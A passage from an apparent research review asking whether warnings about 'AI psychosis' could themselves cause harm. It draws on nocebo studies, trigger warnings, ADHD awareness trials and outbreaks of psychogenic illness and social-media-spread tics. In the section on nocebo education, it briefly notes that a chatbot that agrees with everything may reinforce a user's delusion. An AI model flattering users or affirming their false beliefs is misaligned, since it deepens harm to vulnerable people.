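Bräscher and colleagues told all their participants that electromagnetic exposure can heighten the sense of touch, and Verrender and colleagues sent all of theirs an information sheet describing the symptoms some people attribute to such exposure. The experiments therefore show that a film adds little to what researchers have already told people, but they did not test people who had heard of the danger only from television.

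Of the two warnings that the attorneys general demanded, the permanent on-screen notice resembles the film, and the direct notification is more like the beeping meter. If the WiFi results carry over, the notification is more likely to produce a nocebo effect, though it may also do more good.

The tone of a warning may also matter. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018), in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, used advice from Germany's radiation protection agency instead of a frightening film. All 137 participants read that no harm had been established below the legal limits, and 73 of them also read precautions, such as using a cable where possible. Everyone then sat in front of a fake WiFi antenna. On a four-point scale, average symptoms rose by 0.12 among those who had read the precautions and 0.09 among the others, a difference that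 could easily be due to chance.

How dangerous people thought WiFi was before they arrived was a better predictor. Those who thought it more dangerous expected and reported more symptoms. Years of news coverage might have created those beliefs, in which case an experiment with one leaflet would miss most of the effect. But people prone to symptoms might be more likely to believe that WiFi is dangerous, and this study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

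### Explaining the nocebo effect to people who have it

Crichton and Petrie tested whether knowing about the nocebo effect weakens it. They showed 66 volunteers an alarming film about wind farms, then played them infrasound and recordings of turbine noise for fourteen minutes. Their symptoms increased and their moods worsened. Half the volunteers then watched a film explaining how expectations can produce symptoms, while the other half watched one about how infrasound might disturb the inner ear and sense of balance.

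When participants heard the same noise for another fourteen minutes, symptoms and mood returned to their starting levels in the group that had learned about the nocebo effect. In the other group they stayed worse, and concern about wind farms increased further. The difference between the groups over time was large (partial η² = 0.20 for the number of symptoms). The groups rated their explanations about equally convincing (averages of 82 and 83 out of 100), although only one explanation had good evidence behind it.

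The film about expectations also told people that infrasound was harmless, so reassurance may explain part of its effect. Crichton and Petrie doubt this, because reassurance alone usually does little for people with unexplained symptoms. Some volunteers may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. None of the volunteers had a long-standing complaint, and the researchers didn't check how they felt a week later.

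Other nocebo effects also respond to treatment. Rubanets, Łaska and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal modeling, counterconditioning, and operant conditioning are effective in nocebo hyperalgesia attenuation*, found that three learning procedures reduced nocebo pain equally well. But a belief that gave way after a six-minute film would hardly count as a delusion. The remedy might therefore help a chatbot user who is frightened of becoming psychotic, but there is little reason to expect it to help someone who already is. Offering the same reassurance could also be dangerous, because infrasound from turbines is harmless but a chatbot that agrees with everything may not be. A user whose delusion the chatbot is reinforcing should not be told that the problem is only expectation.

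### Trigger warnings

Experiments with fake WiFi can show whether a warning harms people but not whether it protects them, because fake WiFi is harmless. Trigger warnings, which are notices that a text or video may bring back painful experiences, allow a fairer test because the material that follows them is distressing. Their supporters hope that the warnings let people prepare themselves or stay away.

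Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined twelve studies and found that warnings reliably made people feel worse before they saw the material but made no difference to how they felt afterwards. Life in Mind's summary of the 2022 version of the analysis gives the sizes in standard deviations. Distress beforehand rose by 0.43, though the confidence interval is wide (0.09 to 0.77), and distress afterwards changed by 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10).

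On average, the warnings had little effect on avoidance either (0.06, −0.09 to 0.21), and in some studies they made people more likely to look. Most of the samples included trauma survivors, as The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* points out. But most studies lasted a single session and measured reactions immediately, so they cannot show the effect of seeing the same warning every day for a year.

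These results give some reason to doubt that a permanent notice above a chatbot's text box would put people off using the chatbot. They are weaker evidence about whether the notice could protect people who keep using it. With a trigger warning, people know that something unpleasant is coming but have no new way of dealing with it, whereas a notice explaining that chatbots tend to flatter their users at least gives them a reason to discount the flattery.

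### From headaches to unusual experiences

Researchers have used suggestion to produce experiences that resemble psychosis much more than a headache does. One method uses the "God helmet", which applies weak magnetic fields to the brain. Its developers believed these fields could make people sense an invisible presence. In 2005 Granqvist and colleagues tested this in a double-blind experiment and found that the fields had no effect and that suggestibility was the likelier explanation. Other psychologists then began using inert helmets.

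David Maij and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam took a skateboard helmet to a Dutch festival, where 193 people tried it. Some reported leaving their bodies, moving involuntarily or feeling that invisible beings were present. To make the helmet convincing, the researchers wore lab coats, showed people a brain scanner and played a film in which a professor talked about her own experiences with it, according to IBTimes UK's *This skateboard helmet has induced extraordinary mystical experiences in people*. Maij told PsyPost that the body always produces random sensations, and that people in this setting interpret them "in terms of our suggestion". This is very close to the explanation for wind turbine symptoms.

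People differ greatly in how they respond to suggestion. *An EEG study on the effects of induced spiritual experiences* (van Elk, 2014) found that telling people whether the helmet was on or off had no effect. The strength of their experiences depended instead on whether they believed in the helmet, how easily they became absorbed in things, how much they believed in the paranormal, and their "magical ideation", a tendency to believe in forms of causation that most people in the culture reject. Psychologists originally developed the magical ideation scale to identify people prone to psychosis. A suggestion that has little effect on the average volunteer might therefore have more effect on the people of most concern in warnings about AI psychosis. Experiments on healthy volunteers are poorly suited to detecting this. Verrender and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone receiving treatment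 for an illness.

Conditioning can produce brief hallucinations. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) repeatedly showed people a visual pattern together with a faint tone, then showed the pattern without the tone. People sometimes reported hearing the tone anyway. Those who heard voices in everyday life reported it more often, whether or not they had a psychotic illness. This shows that expectation can create a perception, and that some people are more susceptible than others. But the expectation came from repeatedly pairing a sight with a sound, which a news story cannot do, and what people reported was hearing a tone during a laboratory task.

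Hypnosis comes closest to producing a delusion. Barnier, Cox and colleagues (2008) selected highly hypnotisable people and suggested to them under hypnosis that they would see a stranger in the mirror. Some did, and insisted on it even when the experimenter challenged them. For a few minutes, their belief resembled a real delusion in which patients fail to recognise their own reflection. But these people respond unusually strongly to suggestion, and the researchers removed the belief by cancelling the suggestion.

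Such results do not settle the matter, according to an influential theory of delusions that several of these hypnosis researchers helped develop. The theory holds that a delusion requires both something that makes a strange idea seem plausible, such as an odd experience, and a separate failure to reject the idea when the evidence goes against it. Suggestion can supply the odd experience. The helmet wearers, however, did not need faulty reasoning to believe the helmet worked, because scientists in lab coats had told them it did. Outside hypnosis, none of these experiments produced a belief that survived good evidence against it.

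Expecting a delusion about a chatbot also differs from expecting a headache, because it means expecting to believe something false. Anyone who keeps that in mind has a reason to doubt the belief when it arrives, so a warning that describes the delusion as a delusion may offer some protection. It could still frighten people. An anxious reader might start checking their own thoughts for signs of madness, sleep badly, feel strange the next day and take that as confirmation. Nocebo research makes this sequence plausible, and it would be harmful even if no delusion followed.

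The experiments don show how long a symptom produced by a warning would last. The symptoms from the films were measured over minutes. Bräscher and colleagues found the same nocebo effect a week later, but they had brought people back to the laboratory and repeated the fake exposure. The longest-lasting effect of this kind may be the self-diagnoses in a trial of ADHD awareness workshops, which persisted for at least a week. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve an attempt to give people a lasting delusion, so the fact that no experiment has produced one is weaker evidence that warnings are safe than it would be for headaches. Researchers could, however, give heavy chatbot users different versions of a warning and track their worry, sleep and unusual experiences for several months.

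## Experiments on awareness: does learning about a disorder lead people to diagnose themselves?

Learning about a disorder can lead people to believe they have it, even if they develop no new symptoms. Psychologists have tested this with workshops, articles and social media posts about conditions such as anxiety and ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). In one respect, these experiments are closer to the case of AI psychosis than the ones that used films about wind turbines, because they measure whether people apply a psychiatric label to themselves.

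### How awareness might backfire

Reported rates of mental health problems have risen in many Western countries alongside efforts to raise awareness of them. In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that these efforts cause part of the rise, and called this the prevalence inflation hypothesis. As Sandra and Inzlicht summarise it, awareness campaigns help some people recognise a real problem they had overlooked, as intended, but lead others to report mild distress as a disorder. Some people in the second group then get worse because they act on the label. For example, someone who mistakes ordinary nerves for an anxiety disorder may start avoiding parties, and avoidance tends to make anxiety worse. Foulkes and Andrews added that higher reported rates prompt more campaigns, which raise reported rates further.

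The Melbourne psychologist Nick Haslam describes a slower cultural change called concept creep, in which concepts of harm, such as trauma, bullying and mental disorder, gradually broaden. Vertical creep adds milder cases, as when the criteria for depression expand to include prolonged grief. Horizontal creep adds different kinds of experience, as when people count emotional neglect as trauma. The term "AI psychosis" would creep vertically if people used it for a mild preoccupation with a chatbot, and horizontally if they used it for falling in love with one.

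People can have a broad idea of an illness without knowing much about it. Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, explain the difference with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, or how well someone can tell real cases from other cases, from bias, or how readily they say yes. Someone who says yes readily has a low threshold, so they will spot many real cases but also raise many false alarms. A campaign can improve people's sensitivity, lower their threshold, or do both. Haslam and Tse think the public has become better at recognising mental illness when it is present, but perhaps also more likely to see it when it is absent.

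In *The Mental Illness Self-Labeling Model* (2025), Ahuvia and Link propose that when people label themselves with a disorder such as depression or psychosis, they apply their existing beliefs about it to their own lives. For example, someone who thinks depression is beyond a person's control may stop trying to lift their mood after adopting the label. Ahuvia and Link acknowledge that little research has tested these steps. Haslam and Tse cite a study in which young adults who called themselves depressed felt less in control of their illness, and coped with it less well, than equally depressed young adults who did not. But feeling out of control might also lead a person to adopt the label.

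Sandra and Inzlicht argue that these three theories and the nocebo effect share the same mechanisms. People lower the threshold for what counts as a problem. They pay closer attention to their inner states and interpret ambiguous ones as symptoms. Over time, their expectations, their behaviour and other people's reactions reinforce the interpretation. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might decide that the habit is a symptom, start checking whether their thoughts feel strange, and after a few weeks think of themselves as someone with AI psychosis. The experiments mostly concern the lower threshold. None of the longer studies that Sandra and Inzlicht cite tested whether reinforcement was what made people worse.

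### The ADHD workshops

Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Inform and do no harm*, recruited 215 people aged 18 to 25 at the University of Toronto's Scarborough campus. None had a psychiatric diagnosis, and all had scored below 18 out of 24 on a short ADHD screening test. They believed they were helping to evaluate health workshops. The researchers randomly assigned them, in small groups, to one of three half-hour sessions:

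- *ADHD* (64 people). A doctoral student in clinical psychology presented statistics, symptoms and "hidden signs" of ADHD in adults, and played a video of a well-known advocate describing her own diagnosis. Participants then wrote about whether they recognised the symptoms in themselves.
- *ADHD with nocebo education* (73 people). This group first spent ten minutes learning how negative expectations can lead healthy people to misread normal experiences as signs of a disorder. In the writing exercise, they also considered what else might explain their symptoms.
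- *Sleep* (78 people). This group learned about nightmares, sleep paralysis and theories of dreaming.

Participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the percentage who chose 3 or higher.

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with nocebo education | 26% | 41% | 35% |
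| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

The ADHD workshop raised self-diagnosis by 0.80 on a standardised scale immediately afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.02) and by 0.50 a week later (0.28 to 0.72), compared with the sleep workshop. But the researchers found no overall change in ADHD symptoms, and no difference in memory lapses or distress. Sandra suggests in the University of Toronto's *ADHD awareness may increase false self-diagnosis among young adults* that self-diagnosis is attractive because it "can help make sense of confusing or messy experiences".

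The paper calls this "false self-diagnosis", which is a little strong. The median rating in the ADHD group rose from 1 to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so many of these people had moved from "no" to "maybe". Some of them may also have been right, because the screening test's usual threshold for being at risk is 14 and the researchers excluded only people who scored 18 or more. But if the workshop was mainly helping people with real difficulties to recognise them, people with higher screening scores should have been more likely to change their minds, and they were not (r = −0.04).

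The evidence that symptoms did not change is also weaker than the evidence about beliefs. The symptom questionnaire normally covers six months, and Sandra and colleagues acknowledge that shortening that period to a week may have made it less sensitive to change. A week also gives people little time to act on a new belief about themselves.

Nocebo education roughly halved the immediate effect, to 0.45. A week later, the remaining difference from the sleep group was 0.16 (−0.06 to 0.38), which was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the education had eliminated the false self-diagnosis. But when they filled in missing data with statistical estimates, the difference was 0.26 and significant (0.06 to 0.47). The share of people giving a high rating was also 9 percentage points above its starting level in the nocebo education group, compared with 24 points after the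 ordinary ADHD workshop. The education clearly helped, but it may not have removed the whole effect.

The researchers had excluded the people most likely to have ADHD, so almost every self-diagnosis in the trial was a false alarm. This leaves a more serious uncertainty about whether, in Haslam and Tse's terms, nocebo education made people better at judging whether they had ADHD or only less willing to say they had it. If it only made them less willing, the same ten minutes could persuade people who do have ADHD that they don't. A similar mistake about early psychosis could delay urgent treatment.

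### Which messages change people's minds

The ADHD trial is one of eleven experiments reviewed in *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts* (2026), by Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, who include Sandra and Inzlicht. Several of the others also found changes in how people labelled themselves but not in their symptoms. In one, 654 people saw an invented social media post in which someone disclosed their anxiety beneath a selfie. The caption described anxiety as either normal and common or uncommon and severe. Those who saw the normalising caption were more likely to say they might have an anxiety disorder now or in the future, although they reported no more anxiety. In another, 60 people read a newspaper article that presented food addiction as either scientifically proven or a myth. Those who read that it was real were more likely to diagnose themselves with it,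 but they ate no more indulgent food than the others.

Information about a person's own symptoms seems to have more effect. In one experiment, people filled in a questionnaire. A week later, researchers secretly inflated some of the answers and asked participants to explain them. Participants accepted the false scores as their own, and after another week they reported more of the kinds of distress that the researchers had exaggerated. A chatbot that tells a user "you are showing signs of AI psychosis" is also giving personal feedback, and could change what that user later reports.

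A false label can also lead people to protect themselves. Foulkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which women took a bogus test of their addictive tendencies towards food, and those given high scores then ate fewer calories than those given low ones. A chatbot user who fears becoming deluded might likewise use the chatbot less. But in another experiment, a bogus biological test convinced people that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression, and they became more pessimistic about recovering.

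In another experiment, people who read Twitter posts that presented symptoms as changeable and treatable were more likely to think that people have some control over their mental health than those who read that symptoms were permanent. A story about AI psychosis that includes a recovery might similarly leave readers more hopeful about the condition.

The effect of a message also depends on who delivers it. In the experiment with the selfie, the normalising caption worked partly by making readers like and identify with the person who posted it. Research on persuasion also finds that people are more influenced by messengers who seem authoritative, likeable and similar to themselves. Many press stories about AI psychosis involve a death or a hospital stay, and most chatbot users will not see themselves in those. They might identify more with a likeable former user who describes how an ordinary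 interest slowly got out of hand. Such a person could reach users at real risk, but could also persuade healthy users that they are ill.

There is less evidence about which people are most affected. When researchers showed real public service films about mental illness, viewers with more depressive symptoms more often said the films had hurt them. A film about supporting a friend with mental illness, for example, reminded some of them how few friends they had. Foulkes and colleagues report that people with a less stable sense of self were more likely to diagnose themselves after the ADHD workshop. But Sandra and colleagues write in their account of the trial that this trait did not alter the workshop's effect.

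Some of these results may only reflect people repeating what they have just read, perhaps to be helpful, as when they read that anxiety is common and then say that it is. Foulkes and colleagues raise this problem about the research in general. The ADHD trial is less open to it because the researchers gave participants a cover story, only 12 participants became suspicious, and the change in belief lasted a week.

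### When people's idea of an illness broadens

Payton Jones and Richard McNally tested concept creep in an experiment with 293 people. They taught some participants that trauma means almost any event that causes emotional distress, and others that it means only exceptionally severe events. Everyone then watched a film clip involving a mutilated corpse. Days later, people who had learned the broad definition were more likely to call watching the clip a trauma. According to Foulkes and colleagues, this group did not have more symptoms than the other.

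Haslam and Tse nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence that a broad concept of trauma leads people to develop more symptoms. Jones and McNally's results give this claim only limited support. Participants who considered the clip a personal trauma did report more nightmares and intrusive memories, but the definition the researchers taught them affected their symptoms only indirectly, through their beliefs. Anxious people may be both quicker to call something a trauma and more likely to have nightmares about it.

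News stories could also narrow people's idea of an illness. Jones, Levari and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma*, report this effect for trauma. If the best-known stories about AI psychosis are about killings and suicides, a user who has stopped sleeping and thinks the chatbot has revealed a secret may decide that the term applies only to people in a much worse state. The publicity would then cause missed cases as well as false alarms.

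Outside the laboratory, people with broad concepts of mental disorder diagnose themselves more often. Tse and Haslam asked 474 American adults whether they had a mental disorder, and 42% said they did, most of them with a professional diagnosis. The best predictor was how distressed people were, followed by how broad their concept of mental disorder was (*Do you have a mental illness?*, The Conversation). Among equally distressed people, those with broad concepts were substantially more likely to report a disorder. Tse's doctoral thesis, *What is a Mental Disorder?* (2024), found that broad concepts predicted self-diagnosis and, through it, help-seeking. The researchers acknowledge that the survey does not prove that broad concepts cause self-diagnosis. Receiving a diagnosis may instead broaden a person's concept of disorder.

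A label also affects how other people see the person who has it. In *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues ran two experiments, with 261 and 684 people, in which only some descriptions of mild problems included a diagnosis. The diagnosis could make participants more sympathetic, but it also led them to expect the problems to last longer and to think the person less able to overcome them, according to Scimex's *How does a mental health diagnosis change the way we perceive people?* (2024). A sister who decides that her brother has AI psychosis may become more patient with him but less hopeful about his recovery.

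### School programmes that left some pupils worse off

School programmes give a better idea of whether awareness makes people ill over months, which experiments with a single article or workshop cannot show. Foulkes and colleagues cite a trial of mental health awareness lessons in 153 schools, with 12,166 pupils. Nine to twelve months later, pupils who had taken the lessons had more internalising symptoms, which include anxiety and low mood.

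On average, school mental health programmes bring a small improvement (less than 0.2 standard deviations), though it tends to fade within a year and many of the studies are of low quality. A review of programmes based on mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy found at least one negative effect in 9% of all trials, but in 33% of the high-quality ones. A trial that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a bad one by chance, so this doesn't mean that a third of such programmes do more harm than good. But the higher rate in high-quality trials suggests that weaker trials may miss harm.

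In interviews, some pupils said mindfulness lessons made them dwell on negative thoughts or cry. In two mental health awareness programmes, around half of the pupils interviewed said the lessons had made them feel bad, and some had become anxious while thinking about their own possible symptoms. This fits the theory that awareness makes people pay more attention to their inner states. However, many school programmes combine information with exercises borrowed from therapy, and nobody knows which part causes the harm. Pupils also sit through a whole course of lessons and cannot easily leave, whereas a chatbot user can ignore a notice.

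### The case for awareness

Self-diagnosis can be correct, and one of the main purposes of awareness campaigns is to help people recognise their own illness. Foulkes and colleagues imagine three women who see the same campaign and conclude that they have depression. The first is right, gets treatment and recovers. The second is also right but cannot get help. The third has low mood but not depression, and believing she has depression may make her feel less able to improve things. Counting self-diagnoses in a survey would not distinguish between these cases.

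Diagnosis and awareness can also help people. Dolan (2025), in *Psychiatrists describe the “Rumpelstiltskin effect”*, describes a review's argument that receiving a diagnosis can be therapeutic even before treatment starts. Foulkes and colleagues cite a review of 15 awareness campaigns in eight mostly Western countries, which found that the campaigns reduced stigma, although some of the studies were weak.

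Even the leading critics do not want campaigns to stop. In *The problem with mental health awareness*, Foulkes writes that there is too little evidence to know whether awareness efforts are useless, harmful or worthwhile overall. Sandra wants awareness programmes refined rather than cut back. In *Have we reached peak mental health awareness?*, the Mental Health Foundation accepts that some well-intentioned campaigns do no good, but argues that the aim is to help people live well, which takes more than teaching them to spot signs of distress.

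A mistaken self-diagnosis may still do harm when the person later asks for help. Lisa Lloyd, a clinical psychologist who works with children and adolescents in Britain's National Health Service, describes in The Mental Elf's *Mental health awareness* how young people arrive with a label in mind and can feel rejected if the service turns them away. They may then be slower to ask again. That delay could be dangerous for someone in the early stages of psychosis, whom a clinic might mistake for another worried chatbot user.

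The rise in reported distress may also be mostly real. Nilsen, Stormark and colleagues (2024), in *Time trends in adolescent depressive symptoms from 2010 to 2019 in Norway*, examined 560,712 survey responses in which teenagers rated six symptoms, such as sleep problems and hopelessness about the future. If teenagers had become more willing to describe themselves as depressed, for example, their scores on the question about feeling depressed should have risen faster than their scores on sleep. The researchers found very little change of this kind, yet symptoms rose among girls from 2014 and among boys from 2016. They concluded that changes in reporting were not an important cause of the rise.

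This is good evidence against a change in how teenagers understood particular questions, but the method can't detect an equal rise in their willingness to report all six symptoms. Such a rise would have left the relationships between their answers unchanged, so the analysis would have counted it as a real increase in depression. According to Research.fi's *Can Awareness Backfire?*, researchers in Finland have funding to test the prevalence inflation hypothesis more directly in adolescents.

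### From ADHD to chatbots

Everyone is sometimes forgetful or leaves a project unfinished, so almost anyone can find something familiar in a list of ADHD symptoms. Delusions are much rarer, and few healthy people who read about a man who thought his chatbot was divine will conclude that they share his belief. But articles about AI psychosis may also mention milder signs, such as talking to a chatbot late at night or preferring it to friends. Being "too attached" to a chatbot is as ambiguous as being "too easily distracted", and many heavy users could think it describes them without being close to psychosis.

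The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that warnings change how people label themselves than that warnings make people ill. Even the effect on labels may be smaller for AI-induced delusion than it was for ADHD. The Toronto workshop included an advocate who spoke openly about her diagnosis, which may have made the label easier to accept. Many people will not want to apply the word "psychosis" to themselves because it is frightening.

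In the ADHD trial, Sandra and colleagues treated a move from "no" to "maybe" as a harm because their participants did not have ADHD. The same move could be useful for a user who is starting to become deluded, because it could be enough to make them ring a friend.

Because delusions are rare, a warning that makes people quicker to suspect a problem in themselves will produce many more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 heavy users are becoming deluded. Before a campaign, 20 of these 100 suspect that something is wrong, as do 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 people. Afterwards, 50 of the 100 suspect it, as do 5% of the others, or 4,995 people. The campaign has helped 30 more people recognise a real problem and given 3,996 more a false alarm, or about 133 false alarms for each additional case recognised.

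That might still be worthwhile. The false alarms do very little harm if the 3,996 put their phones away and go to bed earlier, but much more if the worry keeps them awake or they fill the clinics that the other 30 need. A campaign that improved people's sensitivity could help the same 30 with far fewer false alarms.

Researchers could test which of these a warning does by repeating the Toronto trial with heavy chatbot users and a workshop on AI psychosis. They would need to include some people with early signs of psychosis, under medical supervision, so that some self-diagnoses could be correct. Clinicians who did not know which workshop each person had attended would then interview everyone and compare their findings with what people believed about themselves.

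## Outbreaks: when symptoms spread by example

The ADHD workshop changed what people believed about themselves for a week, but it did not give them ADHD. In some outbreaks, people develop the symptoms they have seen in others, occasionally so severely that they need an ambulance. These outbreaks are the best evidence that illness can spread by example, although they hardly ever involve delusions.

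### How investigators recognise mass psychogenic illness

In mass psychogenic illness, real symptoms spread through a group with no physical cause that explains them. The people affected usually blame the same thing, such as a gas leak. In Nepal, a story about a girl murdered near a school seems to have triggered an outbreak among its pupils, according to *A case report of mass conversion disorder*. The DSM-5 lists conversion disorder, in which a person has neurological symptoms that fit no known medical condition, but it has no entry for outbreaks, so doctors can diagnose the patients only one at a time.

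No test can confirm that an outbreak is psychogenic. Investigators look for a poison or an infection, and if they find none, they look at the pattern of cases. In psychogenic outbreaks, doctors find little wrong when they examine patients, and symptoms tend to spread between people who can see one another or are friends. The symptoms affect girls and women more often than boys and men.

Martindale and Mink (2022), in *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, distinguish two types of outbreak. In the anxiety type, people feel dizzy, sick or breathless, and usually recover within a day. In the motor type, they twitch, jerk or shout, and this can go on for weeks or months.

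Patients often resent the diagnosis because they take it to mean that they imagined their symptoms. But the psychiatrist Simon Wessely argues in *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness* (2000) that anxiety produces genuine physical symptoms and that this can happen to anybody. A patient whom nobody believes has a reason to stay ill, because getting better would seem to prove the doubters right. A brief and harmless episode can then become a chronic illness.

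### A smell at a Tennessee high school

On 12 November 1998, a teacher at a high school in McMinnville, Tennessee, noticed a smell like petrol in her classroom. She soon had a headache, nausea and trouble breathing, and several of her students felt ill too. Someone sounded the fire alarm. Emergency crews arrived from three counties, and ambulances took the teacher and some of the students away in front of the others. By the end of the day, 100 people had gone to the local emergency room, and the hospital kept 38 of them overnight.

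Jones, Craig and colleagues (2000) report in *Mass Psychogenic Illness Attributed to Toxic Exposure at a High School* that the fire department, the gas company and state safety officials then found nothing wrong, and the school reopened on Monday 16 November. On Tuesday more students fell ill, ambulances returned, and another 71 people went to the emergency room.

Twelve government agencies joined the investigation. They surveyed the area from the air, explored nearby caves and took more than 220 air samples, but found nothing that could explain the illness. People had fallen ill in 36 classrooms served by several separate ventilation systems. Two people had fallen ill while visiting students in hospital. Forty-one people reported a fever, but the medical records showed only one temperature above 37.7°C.

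A month later, the investigators gave a questionnaire to 284 students, of whom 71 had been ill. Among students who had seen an ill person during the outbreak, 40% had fallen ill themselves, compared with 16% of the others. The gap was wider between students who knew that a classmate was ill and those who didn't (46% against 13%). Students' location in the building before the alarm made no difference. Students who had been ill may have remembered other people's illness better, which would exaggerate the first two differences, but location would probably have mattered if a gas leak had caused the illness.

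The original smell may well have been real. Several drains in the teacher's classroom had dried out, so they could no longer block gas from the pipes. Workers refilled them after the first day, but the second wave still occurred.

Jones and colleagues think intense news coverage probably increased people's anxiety and may have contributed to the second wave. The timing is consistent with this, but the students had also just returned to the same building, and bringing a group back together is known to be able to restart an outbreak. With one school and no comparison, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

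There is better evidence that the response prolonged the fear. The local newspaper ran stories for more than a month after the school had reopened and officials had declared it safe. Local media were still reporting on people with headaches, and there were rumours of a cover-up. Jones and colleagues point out that a vigorous investigation can itself lead people to think there is something to find. Three senior state health officials had suspected a psychogenic cause before the full investigation began, but public anxiety made it hard to stop looking. During the outbreak, officials announced that the tests were normal and the school was safe, without calling the illness psychogenic. The illness then subsided. Jones told The Batavian, a local news site in New York State, that telling a public meeting the real diagnosis was "one of the most stressful things I've done in my entire career".

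The Batavian was interested because of an outbreak in nearby Le Roy. Between August 2011 and January 2012, 19 students there, 18 of them girls, suddenly developed tic-like movements, according to The Hospitalist. Ten had clearly been under serious stress. Some appeared on television talk shows, and outsiders blamed an infection or a vaccine. Good Morning America describes how the story came to include a girl who lived 250 miles away and had only driven through the town. Publicity did not make her ill, but it made the outbreak appear larger by linking her to it.

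A neurologist named Lichter told the UB Spectrum, a student newspaper in Buffalo, that the students who kept appearing in the media were not getting better, while those who accepted the diagnosis and had counselling were. Students who were not improving also had more reason to reject the diagnosis and look for help on television, so this difference does not prove that media appearances prolong symptoms, though it is often taken as proof.

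### Tics that resembled a video

A tic is a sudden, involuntary movement or sound. In Tourette syndrome, tics usually begin in childhood with something simple, such as blinking, and are more common in boys. From 2019, and especially once the pandemic began, clinics in several countries saw teenagers and young adults who had suddenly developed elaborate movements and outbursts. Neurologists call these functional tic-like behaviours, meaning that they come from a problem in how the nervous system is working, with no damage that would explain them.

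*A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) covers 39 studies. The largest was a registry of 294 patients from eight countries, whose median age was 14 and of whom 87% were female. In 70% of them, symptoms reached their worst within a month. About 57% had watched videos of people with tics before their own began.

The clearest evidence of copying comes from Germany. *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2022) describes 32 patients at a clinic in Hanover. About 91% had watched a YouTube channel about Jan Zimmermann, a young man with Tourette syndrome, and many had symptoms like his. The researchers had selected people who had seen such videos, so the 91% doesn't measure how often videos are involved in general. The similarity of the symptoms is more informative, because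 most of the patients had never met each other. Half of them were male, an unusually high proportion, which the researchers attribute to Zimmermann being a man.

*What distinguishes patients with mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2023) compared these 32 people with 1,032 Tourette patients. Obscene or socially inappropriate symptoms occurred in 97% of the first group and 28% of the second. Such symptoms are also common in popular "Tourette" videos on TikTok. *Tourette syndrome research highlights from 2021* describes an analysis in which over half of the videos showed obscene words or gestures and 28% showed people hurting themselves. The new patients therefore resembled the videos more than they resembled ordinary Tourette patients, which suggests that the videos played a part.

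Another early report described six teenage girls who had all watched the same British TikTok creator. Some of them made that creator's particular movements and sounds, according to *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics*.

### How many would have fallen ill anyway?

These studies are case series, which describe patients who have already come to a clinic. They can show that a pattern of symptoms spread, since strangers developed the same odd behaviour after watching the same person's videos, but not how many of them would have become ill in some other way without the videos.

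The pandemic makes this especially hard to judge. In *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of tics*, Jack, Joseph and colleagues (2023) used the medical records of 3.9 million children and teenagers in England. Among girls aged 12 to 18, first records of tics rose from 2.5 per 10,000 a year in 2015–2019 to 13.1 in 2021. This fivefold increase amounts to about one extra girl in a thousand each year. The records had no information about social media and could not be used to tell functional tics from other kinds. Recorded anxiety among children with new tics also rose, from 5.7% to 13.0%.

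Other functional disorders increased too. According to *Functional Tic-like Behaviors*, specialists in the United States saw 60% more new patients with functional movement disorders in the first eight months of the pandemic. Only 4 of the 45 newly diagnosed patients had tics, so tic videos are very unlikely to explain the other 41 cases.

Not every patient with functional tics had seen the videos. In the studies that Gary and colleagues reviewed, the proportion who had ranged from 18% at a Sydney hospital to 100% at a clinic in Calgary. A later Calgary study is more useful because it had comparison groups, and it found that 35 patients with functional tics had been exposed to tic videos no more than people with Tourette syndrome or people with neither condition. The patients did not seem more suggestible either, but they had far more depression and panic disorder than the people with neither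 condition. The study was small, and if nearly every teenager has seen such videos, exposure cannot distinguish those who fall ill even if it contributes to their illness. Still, the result suggests that vulnerability is an important part of the explanation.

Symptoms can also spread by example in person. In autumn 2021, eight girls at a small rural high school in Minnesota developed tics within five weeks. Firestone, Holzbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid onset of functional tic-like behaviors among adolescent girls*, found that each girl knew at least one other affected girl. Only three had watched tic videos beforehand, one of them more than once or twice. All eight had a history or current symptoms of anxiety or depression. Firestone and colleagues concluded that the girls had probably picked up the movements from one another.

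Most patients in a later follow-up had improved. For *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness*, Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 of the Hanover clinic's patients after an average of 26 months. Seven had recovered completely, 16 were much better, three were slightly better and four were unchanged. Those who had waited longer to see a specialist improved less. Eleven said that simply learning the correct diagnosis had helped.

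Spending less time on social media made no detectable difference. Patients who had cut down reported an average improvement of 73%, compared with about 65% for those who had not, a gap that could easily be chance in such small groups. But the researchers measured total time online, not how often patients still watched people with tics. They also could not tell whether the videos mattered at the start but stopped mattering once the symptoms became a habit.

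In some patients, new symptoms replaced the old. Among 43 adolescents at a London hospital, about two-thirds had improved or recovered from their tics at follow-up, but the proportion with other functional symptoms had risen from 60% to 75%. This would fit an illness that had other causes, with the videos mainly determining which symptoms appeared. If so, a public warning that stopped people copying tics might have left some of them with functional seizures instead.

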